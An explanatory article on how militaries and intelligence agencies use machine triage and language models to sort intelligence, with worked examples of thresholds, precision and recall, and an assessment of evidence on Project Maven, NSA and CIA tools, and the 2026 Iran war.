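# Machine triage of classified intelligence: accuracy, automation bias, oversight and testing in military analysis

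## What does it mean to have a machine sort secret intelligence?

Machine triage is the use of software to rank, label or filter incoming intelligence so that people review only part of it. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use it on intercepted calls and messages, satellite and drone imagery, and written reports, which arrive faster than analysts can get through them. Analysts see the highest-ranked items first and may never see the lowest-ranked ones, so the software can influence a decision about whom to attack even when a person makes every decision. Much of the practice is secret. Public knowledge of it comes from official statements, leaked documents, unnamed officials quoted in the press, and studies of similar civilian software, and these sources are not equally reliable.

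### Two meanings of "classify"

Security classification means giving a government document a secrecy level. In the United States, the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels according to the harm a leak could reasonably be expected to cause: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with delegated authority may make the original decision to classify a document, and if they significantly doubt which level fits, they must choose the lower one.

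In machine learning, to classify an item is to assign it to a category. For example, a model might label a photograph "missile launcher" or a message "relevant". What follows is mainly about this kind of machine classification.

The US State Department has trained a model to sort old diplomatic cables into those it can release and those it must keep secret, using machine classification to help with security classification. The cables are about 25 years old and aren't needed for urgent military decisions, but the same method would work for sorting live intercepts. The programme is also unusually well documented, as the department has published how the model works, including its cut-off scores.

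### From collection to the commander

In *AI and Expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal, Martin describes intelligence as delegation. A military planner cannot inspect an enemy's missile sites himself, so he relies on an intelligence service to observe them and interpret what it sees. With machine triage, the service in turn delegates part of that work to software.

Intelligence agencies describe their work as a cycle, though in practice the stages overlap. ODNI's *What is Intelligence?*, a public guide from the office that oversees the American agencies, lists the steps as direction, collection, processing, exploitation and dissemination, and counts senior military commanders among the customers. Other agencies divide the work a little differently. The cycle starts when somebody asks a question. Collectors then gather intercepted signals, images and accounts from human sources. Processing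 turns this material into something an analyst can use, and the FBI lists decryption, translation and "data reduction" under this step. Analysts work out how the pieces fit together, what is happening and what may come next. Their report goes to the person who asked, whose further questions start the process again, as CIA's *The intelligence cycle* notes.

Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a study commissioned by two British intelligence bodies, write that AI enters intelligence work at collection or at processing. In a leaked newsletter from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, Kulman (2006) described a prototype filter that would work close to the point of collection. The article, *Dealing With a ‘Tsunami’ of Intercept*, explained that the filter would identify the language of a text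 as it passed along a high-speed link, because the agency could not send everything it found back to its analysts. An item dropped that early may never reach a database, so nobody could retrieve it later.

Further along, a machine can label intercepts by speaker or dialect and rank them. *For Media Mining, the Future Is Now! (conclusion)* (Picone, 2006) set out a plan for "Intelligence Value Estimation", which would use analysts' past behaviour to predict which intercepts they would want, much as Amazon predicts what a shopper will buy. The best five would be at the top of the queue each morning. Such a model would be trained on what analysts used to open, which is only a proxy for what mattered. The newsletter describes a capability under development and does not show that the agency ever relied on it. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, presents something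 very similar as already working, with the same figures of 90 languages and millions of calls. The two descriptions are so alike that the piece may simply be based on the old plan.

Language models have extended automation to analysis and reporting, where they can summarise sets of documents or draft reports. According to the same piece in The Cipher Brief, the CIA uses them to summarise public sources, and its deputy director expects them to help analysts draft reports within a few years.

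### Why agencies turned to machines

Agencies use machines to sort intelligence because of its volume, which has long been a problem. In *Statement for the Record*, Hayden (2002), then director of the NSA, told Congress that the agency had lost about a third of its staff during the 1990s. In the same decade, the number of mobile phones worldwide grew from 16 million to 741 million, and international telephone traffic grew from 38 billion minutes to over 100 billion.

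Hayden was testifying about the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the hours before them, the NSA had obtained two pieces of information suggesting that people with terrorist connections expected something significant that day. Unnamed sources told CBS News that the wording was "tomorrow is zero hour" and "the match begins tomorrow". The agency could not report either until 12 September because of the processing involved. Hayden answered his critics with a list of questions that still describe the triage problem well. He asked whether a machine can sort calls by language in a place where one conversation may use several, whether the material arrives in a stream or in batches, and whether analysts start with the oldest or the newest.

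The evidence does not show that better sorting would have given warning. The two items contained no details of time, place or method. Over the same summer the NSA had already passed on more than 30 warnings of something imminent, none of which matched an attack, and faster sorting would have added two more vague ones.

"Volume has always been a problem," David Imbordino, head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said in September 2026, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). He hoped AI would let analysts "triage so much more" and speed up evaluations that now take days or weeks. He was describing what the agency is looking into, so his remarks show what it intends more than what it already does.

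Hughes and colleagues argue that the volume of material may give agencies a duty to use AI. British standards require an assessment to be comprehensive, and an agency that refuses to use AI when there is too much material for people to read may fall short of that. They also give the best reason for doubt, which is that triage software tuned too closely to familiar patterns may keep returning to the same part of the material and neglect the rest. Analysts would then see a narrower range of material, even though coverage would look wide because the machine had processed everything.

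### One message through a scoring model

Suppose an agency intercepts a two-minute telephone call in Dari. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Software identifies the language, transcribes the speech and translates it. A scoring model then compares the text, along with details such as the time and the two telephone numbers, with patterns from thousands of earlier calls that analysts had marked relevant or irrelevant. The model gives the call a single score, 0.83.

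The model gives the call a score from 0 to 1, which expresses how closely the call resembles the relevant ones in its training material. The score may not be a probability, though people often read it as one. A score of 0.83 means an 83 per cent chance of relevance only if the engineers have checked that about 83 per cent of items scoring around 0.83 were relevant. Statisticians call this property calibration.

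The agency has set its threshold, the score above which an item goes to a person, at 0.70, so the call joins a queue ordered by score. It is thirty-first. The analyst on duty can review forty calls in a shift and reaches this one in the afternoon. She plays the original, since the translation may be wrong, and asks the questions Hayden said his staff ask thousands of times a day: who is talking, whether they seem to know anything, and whether recent events explain their words. She writes a short report. Another analyst compares it with imagery and other reporting, and a commander receives a paragraph.

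If the call had scored 0.65, it would have stayed in storage. Even with a score above the 0.70 threshold, it would have gone unread if forty other calls had scored higher that day. The number of analysts on shift also limits which calls get read, especially on busy days. Somebody has to choose the threshold, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. A lower threshold catches more of the important calls but also gives analysts more unimportant ones to read.

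The State Department's model scores cables from 0 to 1. Stehle, Gersch and colleagues explain in *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (2024) that a cable scoring near 0 resembles those that reviewers released in the past, and one scoring near 1 resembles those they withheld. The model recommends release below 0.10 and continued secrecy above 0.90, and everything in between goes to a person. Jeffery Charlston, who heads the department's review division, reported the first results in an article for the American Historical Association (2023). The model marked 72,891 of 121,536 cables from 1998 for release and 1,427 for continued secrecy, and left 47,218 undecided. Reviewers then checked a sample of the model's decisions, and the team retrained it on the corrections. The undecided share fell from 39 per cent to 8, and people ended up deciding about a fifth of the cables.

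Staff also continue to label training examples when necessary, run quality checks and watch for topics that drift over the years, according to the US Department of State's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). Unlike a wartime intelligence cell, the department had documents in a uniform format, several years of finished human decisions to learn from, and time to check.

### When a language model writes the conclusion

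If the same analyst uses a language model, she can load two hundred documents, ask whether a certain brigade is preparing to move, and get back a fluent paragraph concluding that it probably is. The documents have no scores, so she can't lower a threshold or look further down a queue, and she can't tell from the paragraph alone which documents influenced it. The model generated the word "probably" like the rest of the text, and its error rate is unknown unless somebody has tested how often such statements come true.

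Hughes and colleagues warn that a model's output may blend sources of very different reliability, and they want language models to cite sources accurately so that analysts can verify the information. Citations help an analyst catch fabrication, meaning fluent statements that the sources do not support. They help less with omission, because a document left out of the output has no citation to follow.

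Human reports have a version of this fault, although a commander puzzled by one can at least call the analyst. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that the finished document usually leaves out the hypotheses and source biases the analyst weighed. The article expresses hope that AI tools could record each of those steps in a log that others can audit. That would be an improvement, provided the log recorded what actually produced the conclusion.

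Models that score messages and models that draft answers differ most in who does the interpreting. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, describes the core of an analyst's work as forming hypotheses, judging between competing interpretations, assessing confidence and bringing out dissent. A scoring model leaves all of that to the analyst and affects only the material she has to work with, while a model that drafts the answer takes over some of it. The difference depends more on how a model is used than on its technology, since an agency can also have a language model put a single label on each message and then test it like any other classifier.

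### Counting right and wrong answers

Testing a classifier means comparing its output with ground truth, the correct answer for each item. The table shows the four possible outcomes for an invented batch of 1,000 messages, 100 of which are relevant.

| | Machine flags the message | Machine does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevant (100)** | True positive: 80 | False negative: 20 |
| **Irrelevant (900)** | False positive: 90 | True negative: 810 |

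Four measures follow from these counts:

- Recall is the share of relevant items that the machine flags: 80 ÷ (80 + 20), or 80 per cent.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are relevant: 80 ÷ (80 + 90), or about 47 per cent.
- The false-positive rate is the share of irrelevant items that the machine wrongly flags: 90 ÷ (90 + 810), or 10 per cent.
- The base rate is the share of all items that are relevant: 100 ÷ 1,000, or 10 per cent.

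A commander who fears surprise cares most about recall. The analyst notices the low precision, because more than half of what this machine sends her is irrelevant. Precision also falls as relevant items become rarer, even if the model doesn't change.

The State Department deliberately accepted unequal error rates. Charlston reported that, in a test on cables from 1997, the model's decisions to release were correct 99.29 per cent of the time and its decisions to withhold only 81.43 per cent. Wrongly releasing a secret does more harm than wrongly withholding a cable for a little longer, and people review every decision to withhold.

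The table leaves out two difficulties. False negatives can be found only if somebody reads a sample of what the machine rejected, which is the reading that triage is meant to save. Ground truth is also usually another person's judgement, which can be wrong. In a second round of checks on the 1998 cables, State Department reviewers agreed with only 58.1 per cent of the model's decisions to withhold, where the team had expected 85 per cent. Stehle and colleagues traced the gap to a misreading of the guidance and settled it by going over the policy again with the reviewers. If the team had treated the reviewers' answers as correct, it would have counted the reviewers' mistakes as the model's errors.

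### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

Software that advises a person, who formally keeps the decision, is a decision-support system, and its value depends on how that person treats the advice. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of West Point cadets, describe the two forms it usually takes:

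- An omission error is missing something because the machine raised no alert. An analyst watching drone video overlooks a launcher in plain view because no box appeared around it.
- A commission error is acting on machine advice that is wrong. An analyst reports a launcher because the label on the screen is "launcher", though the picture shows a lorry carrying pipes.

Triage makes the first of these harder to identify. An analyst who never opens low-scoring messages is using the system as its designers intended, and she may miss something important even if she is paying attention. Whether that counts as bias depends on the system's recall, the share of relevant messages that it scores high, and she may never have seen that figure.

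Algorithm aversion means rejecting machine advice that is more reliable than the alternative. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. Kahn and colleagues treat algorithm aversion and automation bias as separate faults, so reducing one in a crew need not cause the other.

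## Which militaries and agencies use machine triage, and for what?

Most of the public evidence about machine triage comes from the United States. The Pentagon has demonstrated parts of its main system at conferences and acknowledges using AI tools in the 2026 war with Iran. Much of the rest of the US evidence comes from leaks and unnamed officials. Other countries publish less, and their claims are harder to check.

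### Imagery: from drone video to the Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to label objects in drone footage with computer vision software. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a Georgetown University study, traces it to a memo by Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense. Work created a team to bring machine learning into military operations and put Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, in charge.

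The armed forces did not have enough people to watch all their drone footage. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the recordings, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Satellites produce even more imagery. In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite imaging company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of Maxar's images.

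Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, which makes software for combining data, soon became the main contractor. The project's purpose also changed. Cukor wanted to connect intelligence more closely with operations, and he found willing partners in the 18th Airborne Corps, an army formation that deploys at short notice. According to Probasco's interviews, the change moved money and attention from intelligence analysis to artillery, which caused friction between the two communities.

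That work produced the Maven Smart System, a map-based platform that combines the output of computer-vision models with other intelligence and the positions of friendly forces. The wider programme, which also produces the models, is still called Project Maven. Press reports often call both "Maven".

American forces used earlier versions during the withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021 and to support Israel after the attacks of 7 October 2023, according to Mail.ru's *WP*, a Russian summary of Washington Post reporting. In early 2024 Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that computer vision had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, calls this the US military's first such public statement about individual strikes.

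Maven has since spread well beyond its first users. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it now has roughly 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. The Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract from $480 million to $1.3 billion, according to a Reuters report carried in The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it a stable place in the budget. By September, it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

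Maven is much worse than human analysts at recognising objects, according to Pentagon data reported by Air Force Times. The figures above do not measure how well the software does this.

### From a detection to a target nomination

A target nomination is a proposal that a commander approve something for attack. Public demonstrations and Probasco's account of army exercises make it possible to follow an object from a camera to a nomination, and on to a strike:

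1. Sensors send data to the platform. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book on Project Maven CSIS cites. They can include drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents.
2. A computer-vision model finds an object that resembles something in its training data, such as a vehicle or a launcher. A yellow box appears around the object on the user's screen.
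3. An analyst checks the label and accepts or rejects it.
4. Staff establish what the object is and exactly where it is. They remove anything they may not lawfully attack and rank the rest by priority. What remains can go forward as a nomination.
5. An algorithm ranks the aircraft or weapons that could carry out the strike. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
6. The request goes through the chain of command, and somebody with the authority to do so approves or refuses it.
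7. If the strike goes ahead, sensors record the result and analysts assess the damage.

The machine has the most influence at step 2, because an object without a yellow box enters the process only if somebody finds it another way.

Users can also turn the models off. Probasco heard that soldiers had disabled algorithms when they noticed accuracy falling, and that they once asked the developers to adjust the software after a change in the weather caused the drop. This safeguard is sensible, but it relies on soldiers noticing the problem.

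For some targets, people do the first sorting and a machine provides a second check. Former military leaders interviewed for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* said that Central Command keeps a list of fixed sites, which it has compiled over decades and which military lawyers examine. People review each site again in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack, and if something seems wrong, they can send it for closer analysis by computer vision.

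Cukor, who led Project Maven, has said that before such software existed his colleagues spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. He has an interest in a comparison that favours the software, and the figures sound like an impression. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It describes features that might make this possible, such as labels that are easy to check, but cites no measurement of the quality of the decisions.

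### Twenty people and a cell of two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven's efficiency, from Probasco's study, is that the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the American cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS repeats the claim and calls it the most striking public measure of the system's productivity.

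The claim is about a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began in 2020. The corps practised finding, checking and striking targets, first in simple simulations and eventually with live rounds against practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed participants between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. The study gives no source for the comparison and does not define "performance", which could mean the number of targets handled in a day, the time spent on each, or something else. It also does not show that the smaller cell made as few mistakes as the larger one.

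The two headcounts may also cover different work. Probasco counts at least 21 software and AI companies that helped develop the system. Their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises to teach them and collect complaints, and are presumably not among the 20. An exercise also lacks much of what kept the staff in Iraq busy, such as a real enemy in hiding and real civilians. Soldiers had previously moved data between systems by hand, so the claim is reasonable evidence that software removed a great deal of clerical work, but weak evidence that 20 people could run a war's urgent targeting as safely as 2,000.

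Two other figures from the corps need similar care. The first is 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets. Army leaders hope to reach that rate, but Probasco does not report that they have. The second comes from General John Cogbill, one of the corps's commanders, who told a conference in 2024 that a "target pass" now takes less than a minute, C4ISRNET reported. According to the government technology site MeriTalk, he said in his speech that software first identifies potential targets and the unit then passes them digitally to a shooter. The minute therefore seems to cover the handover and may not include the time a person spends deciding whether the target is real.

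The exercises continue, and in a recent one soldiers practised moving a rocket launcher by transport aircraft while receiving targeting data through Maven, according to the US Department of War (the Pentagon).

### Intercepts: the NSA's language and voice tools

Public knowledge of how the NSA sorts intercepts comes mostly from leaks, and it is old. The agency's 2006 newsletters described a filter that identified the language of text passing through it and a plan to rank intercepts by their likely value. Other leaked documents, published by the news site The Intercept in 2015, describe tools already in use on speech. From 2004, one of these tools, RHINEHART, let analysts search recorded calls for chosen words. A successor, VoiceRT, was first deployed in Baghdad and was designed to index a million recordings a day.

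These tools produce a rough transcript or a string of likely sounds, which a computer can search much faster than a person can listen. The transcript doesn't have to be good enough to read. If it captures the word "convoy" in one call out of thousands, an analyst can play that call and ignore the rest. But a call may never match any search if its speakers mumble or use a dialect the software handles badly.

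Speaker identification software reduces a voice to a set of measurements, often called a voiceprint, and compares it with voiceprints from earlier recordings. The comparison produces a similarity score, so someone must again choose a threshold. An analyst can then search for every call that seems to involve a particular person, even if he keeps changing telephones. Leaked documents that The Intercept reported on in 2018 show that the NSA used the technique on recordings attributed to Saddam Hussein.

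Less is publicly known about the NSA's machine translation, and little about how any of these tools have changed since. According to CSIS, Maven can combine intercepted signals, among other data, with imagery, so the NSA's sorting may now affect what appears on a targeting officer's map. No public source describes how the NSA's tools connect to Maven.

### Text: the CIA's tools and its first machine-written report

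The CIA ran more than 300 AI projects in 2025, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a speech on 9 April 2026. These projects cover data processing and translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reported that Ellis also described planned AI "coworkers" that would help to draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards for analysis. They would also help with triage and point out trends for people to examine.

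Ellis also said that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. A week later, Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described the report as written "without human involvement", though it also said the report "may be" the first of its kind. Government Executive's wording is weaker, and a person could still have commissioned an AI-generated report, supplied the documents and corrected the text. None of these accounts gives the report's subject, length or readers, or describes how anyone checked it. The speech is good evidence that the CIA has tried generating a report with AI, but it doesn't show whether the agency would let such a report reach a president or a commander.

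Key judgements are the conclusions at the front of an intelligence assessment, and often the only part a busy customer reads. Drafting them is therefore part of the interpretation, although Ellis said that the tools would not "do the thinking" for analysts.

### Chatbots on classified networks

Military staff can now use commercial language models for both unclassified and secret work. GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, provides them for unclassified work. Secret material requires separate, isolated networks, and getting a model onto them takes much longer. Anthropic, an American AI company, was the first developer of leading models to get one onto these networks. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's language model, Claude, to classified networks, and Claude went on to power the language features of Maven.

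CSIS obtained unpublished Palantir documents that describe several of these features. One, called Maven Threads, lets users upload documents and ask questions about them. Another lets units build assistants that draw on the units' own information. A third helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies, normally a slow legal process. Sean Batir, who until 2025 was Maven's chief technology officer at the agency that handles satellite imagery, told Manson that language models can also take in thousands of computer-vision detections and look for patterns over time. Errors in those detections can then become part of the evidence the language model uses.

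On the unclassified side, one official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that staff may not bring him a product unless they have run it through AI at least once. Another complained that the government's version could not build agents (programs that carry out several steps by themselves) or work inside his email. He said he could do in 20 minutes at home, with Claude, what took four hours on government systems. Claims about the capabilities of commercial models may therefore not apply to the restricted versions that officials use.

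The Pentagon wants AI models trained on classified material, such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, according to Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole modelli AI addestrati con dati militari*, a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. This training might make the models better informed, but experts warn that it might also lead them to reveal secrets to users without the clearance to see them.

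### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Within days, Central Command confirmed that it was using AI to sort intelligence. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman, said the tools did the initial screening of incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on verification and higher-level work, according to a news report in Jewish World Review. Hawkins did not say what share of the data the screening removed.

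The evidence on Claude's role comes from less open sources. According to Mail.ru's summary of the Washington Post, the Pentagon began integrating Claude into Maven in late 2024 to identify possible targets, track logistics and summarise intelligence from the field. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a reprint of a BBC report, cites former officials, contractors and others who said that users organised satellite images and drone footage in Maven, then fed the data to Claude and other language models to identify potential targets, among other purposes. A source who had seen Palantir demonstrate the technology said officials often used it to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. The general tasks are credible because several sources agree on them, but how often officers adopted the suggestions, and how often those were wrong,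 remains secret.

Four claims about speed and scale have circulated widely:

- Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video that AI can turn processes that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". DefenseScoop also quotes him as saying that people will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He did not name the processes.
- An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses American satellite imagery, told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a further fivefold gain. GZERO Media (2026) puts the second figure as five times as many targets a day.
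- CSIS wrote that Maven helped the United States to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. It gives no source for the earlier level.
- The Decoder cited reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

The number of targets struck is the firmest of these because the military announced it, but the explanations for it are much less certain. Cooper called the campaign nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, which is hard to reconcile with a tenfold gain from software, although the two comparisons may count different things. The number also depends on how many aircraft and missiles were in the region. Striking 1,000 targets is also different from having a model suggest them, and the similar figures may have encouraged people to confuse the two. If many of the first day's targets came from Central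 Command's decades-old list, Claude could have helped to retrieve or rank them without having found them.

On the first day a missile also hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing at least 175 people. The public evidence does not establish whether AI had a role. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command would not say, citing its investigation. Semafor's sources blamed human error. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls the role of AI unclear but also refers to an AI-generated target list that included the school.

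### Which models the Pentagon uses now

The Pentagon now uses models from OpenAI and xAI in Maven, and says it no longer uses Anthropic's at all. The change followed a contract dispute in which the Pentagon demanded the right to any lawful use of Claude, and Anthropic refused to remove terms that restricted its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, the day before the war began, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, set a six-month deadline for phasing out Anthropic's products.

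Accounts of what happened next conflict. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved "months ago". In early October, several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before, in intelligence work and operations against Iran. Multiple sources described it as embedded in Maven. The Pentagon replied that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, then said on television that Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced" without affecting operations. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) notes that Sankar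 speaks as a contractor to the military.

The statements from October agree that Claude is no longer used, but they conflict on when its use ended. Some offices may have kept it after the main Maven service changed, or Michael may have described the move as finished while it was still under way.

Michael said that Maven's users like the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's Claude and find xAI's Grok much faster than both. He gave no test results, and neither popularity nor speed shows that a model misses fewer important reports. Google also has an agreement to supply classified networks, but CSIS could not establish whether its models would be available in Maven. Whatever officers learned about Claude's typical mistakes during the war may not apply to its replacements.

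### Ukraine, Israel, Britain and China

Ukraine's Delta is a digital map of the battlefield that combines reports from drones, satellites, sensors and troops. Volunteers and the defence ministry developed it, and the government formally adopted it in 2023. A connected tool called Avengers does the triage by searching video for Russian equipment. The ministry has claimed that Avengers detects about 12,000 items a week. That figure may count the same tank many times, and it does not show how many detections were false. Air Force Times reported that Ukrainian drone companies told Military Times that a human operator always makes the final decision to strike. However, the companies were describing their drones, and software may have found the target the operator is looking at.

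In November 2023, Israel's army said on its website that a system called Habsora, or the Gospel, extracts intelligence quickly and automatically and recommends targets to a human researcher. The army's stated aim is for the machine's recommendation to match the researcher's own identification completely. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the news site Ynet that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day in the war of 2021. He was comparing a period that included years of relative quiet with eleven days of fighting, and his figures count recommendations without showing how many were correct. Intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the magazine +972 said the Gospel recommended buildings to bomb, unlike Lavender, a separate system that scored individual people.

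British agencies have confirmed less. Semafor notes that MI6, the foreign intelligence service, was using AI in 2024. In a joint newspaper article that year, its chief and the head of the CIA wrote that their services used generative AI to summarise material and to find important information in large amounts of data. Because both were serving chiefs, the article is good evidence that the services use such tools, but it gives no details about how well they work. The British Army also tested Asgard, a network that links sensors, AI and weapons, during a 2025 exercise in Estonia.

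Most evidence of Chinese practice comes from purchasing records and patents. Georgetown researchers studied 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment from 2020 and found intelligence and surveillance among the main purposes. In 2025 Recorded Future, a security company, concluded from similar material that the Chinese armed forces had probably begun to adapt language models for intelligence work. Tenders and patents show that military units wanted such tools or that someone proposed them, but not that analysts use them to inform decisions.

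| System | Material | What the machine decides | What a person decides | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven computer vision (US) | Drone video, satellite and radar images | Which objects to mark | Whether the label is right, whether the target is lawful, whether to strike | Good on the workflow, from official demonstrations; poor on speed |
| Language models in Maven (US) | Detections, reports, uploaded documents | What to include in a summary, which possible targets to suggest | Whether to accept the output and act on it | Fair on the tasks, from several unnamed sources and company documents; poor on performance |
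| NSA language and voice tools (US) | Intercepted calls and texts | Language, likely words, likely speaker | Which items to hear in full and report | Good but old, from leaked documents |
| CIA tools (US) | Intelligence reports and foreign-language material | Translations, trends to flag, draft wording; the text of at least one report | Final judgements, by the agency's account | Fair on their existence, from a public speech; no detail on checking |
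| Delta with Avengers (Ukraine) | Mainly drone video | Which equipment to mark | Whether to strike, by the account of officials and companies | Fair on use; the weekly count is the ministry's own |
| Gospel (Israel) | Several kinds of intelligence on sites in Gaza | Which targets to recommend | Whether to approve them | Fair on its purpose, from the army and unnamed officers; disputed on the quality of human checks |
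| MI6 tools (Britain) | Large collections of data and text | What to summarise or bring to an analyst's attention | Not public in detail | Good on their existence, from the service's chief; almost nothing on results |
| Chinese military tools | Probably imagery and text | Unknown | Unknown | Poor, from tenders and patents |

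## How accurate is machine triage?

The usefulness of machine triage depends as much on how rare the important items are as on how good the machine is. In intelligence work those items are very rare, so even a machine that scores well in tests may send analysts mostly false alarms. Most public measurements come from academic experiments on commercial images or old government documents. The few that concern military and intelligence systems come from leaks and the press.

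### When relevant items are rare

Suppose an agency collects 100,000 intercepts in a day, of which 100 are relevant, and its machine has a recall of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. The machine flags 95 of the relevant intercepts, but also 4,995 of the 99,900 irrelevant ones. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged intercepts are relevant, a precision of about 2 per cent.

The machine still saves a great deal of work. At forty intercepts a shift, analysts would need 2,500 shifts to review everything, but about 127 to review what the machine flagged. If the false-positive rate fell to 0.5 per cent with the same recall, there would be about 500 false alarms, precision would rise to about 16 per cent, and the review would take 15 shifts. In both cases, five important intercepts would stay in storage among more than 90,000 irrelevant ones.

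A supplier might describe the first machine as "95 per cent accurate", which is true if accuracy has its usual meaning, the share of all items labelled correctly. But a machine that flagged nothing would be 99.9 per cent accurate by that definition, because it would be right about all 99,900 irrelevant intercepts while missing every relevant one. Some researchers therefore average a machine's success rates on relevant and irrelevant items, and they call this average "accuracy" too. A machine that flags nothing scores only 50 per cent on that measure. A commander who hears "95 per cent accurate" can't tell which measure the speaker used, and neither one shows how many of the flagged items are irrelevant.

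### Moving the threshold

Moving the threshold trades missed items for false alarms. The table shows how this might change one model's results on the same 100,000 intercepts. These figures are also invented.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Important intercepts missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 20% | 1 | 19,980 | 0.5% |
| Medium | 95% | 5% | 5 | 4,995 | 2% |
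| High | 70% | 0.5% | 30 | about 500 | 12% |

To reach a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent while keeping recall at 95 per cent, an agency needs a better model or more information about each intercept. The best setting depends on how much harm a miss would do. An agency watching for a missile attack might accept 20,000 false alarms to catch one more warning, if it had the staff to check them, but it would be unlikely to do so for routine reports on troop movements.

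A recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016) trained models on nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s to predict which ones officials had classified, using features such as military operations and high-level communications. The models found 90 per cent of the classified cables with a false-positive rate below 11 per cent. At an 11 per cent rate, precision would be about 89 per cent if half of the cables were classified, but below 1 per cent if only one in a thousand were.

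### Finding missile sites and tanks

According to a popular story about machine triage, people and a computer each found 90 per cent of the Chinese surface-to-air missile sites in a set of satellite images, but the computer took 42 minutes and people took 80 times as long. Merchant (2023), in *Congress to the intel community*, an Associated Press article, takes the story from a book by the Stanford professor Amy Zegart and says the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency held the test in 2017.

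The figures match a University of Missouri experiment, which Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017) published as *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*. In the experiment, however, 90 per cent was not the share of sites found, and the computer did not work alone. The 90 per cent is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

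The team chose an area of about 94,000 square kilometres in south-eastern China, near Taiwan, which contained 16 known missile sites by the end of the study. Three students searched the images by eye. They had about 700 hours' experience of studying such images but had never looked for missile sites, and they received an hour's briefing. The team also trained an image-recognition model on 94 sites elsewhere in China, using altered copies of each picture as extra examples. The model searched the area in 19.7 million small, overlapping squares, and software grouped the squares the model had flagged into 2,079 possible sites. Four novices and two people with more experience then accepted or rejected these sites one at a time.

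| Who searched | Method | Average time | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three students with some experience | By eye | 60 hours | 85.4% | 95.2% | 90.0% |
| Four novices | Machine's shortlist | 42 minutes | 85.9% | 94.8% | 89.9% |
| Two experienced people | Machine's shortlist | 43 minutes | 93.8% | 100% | 96.8% |

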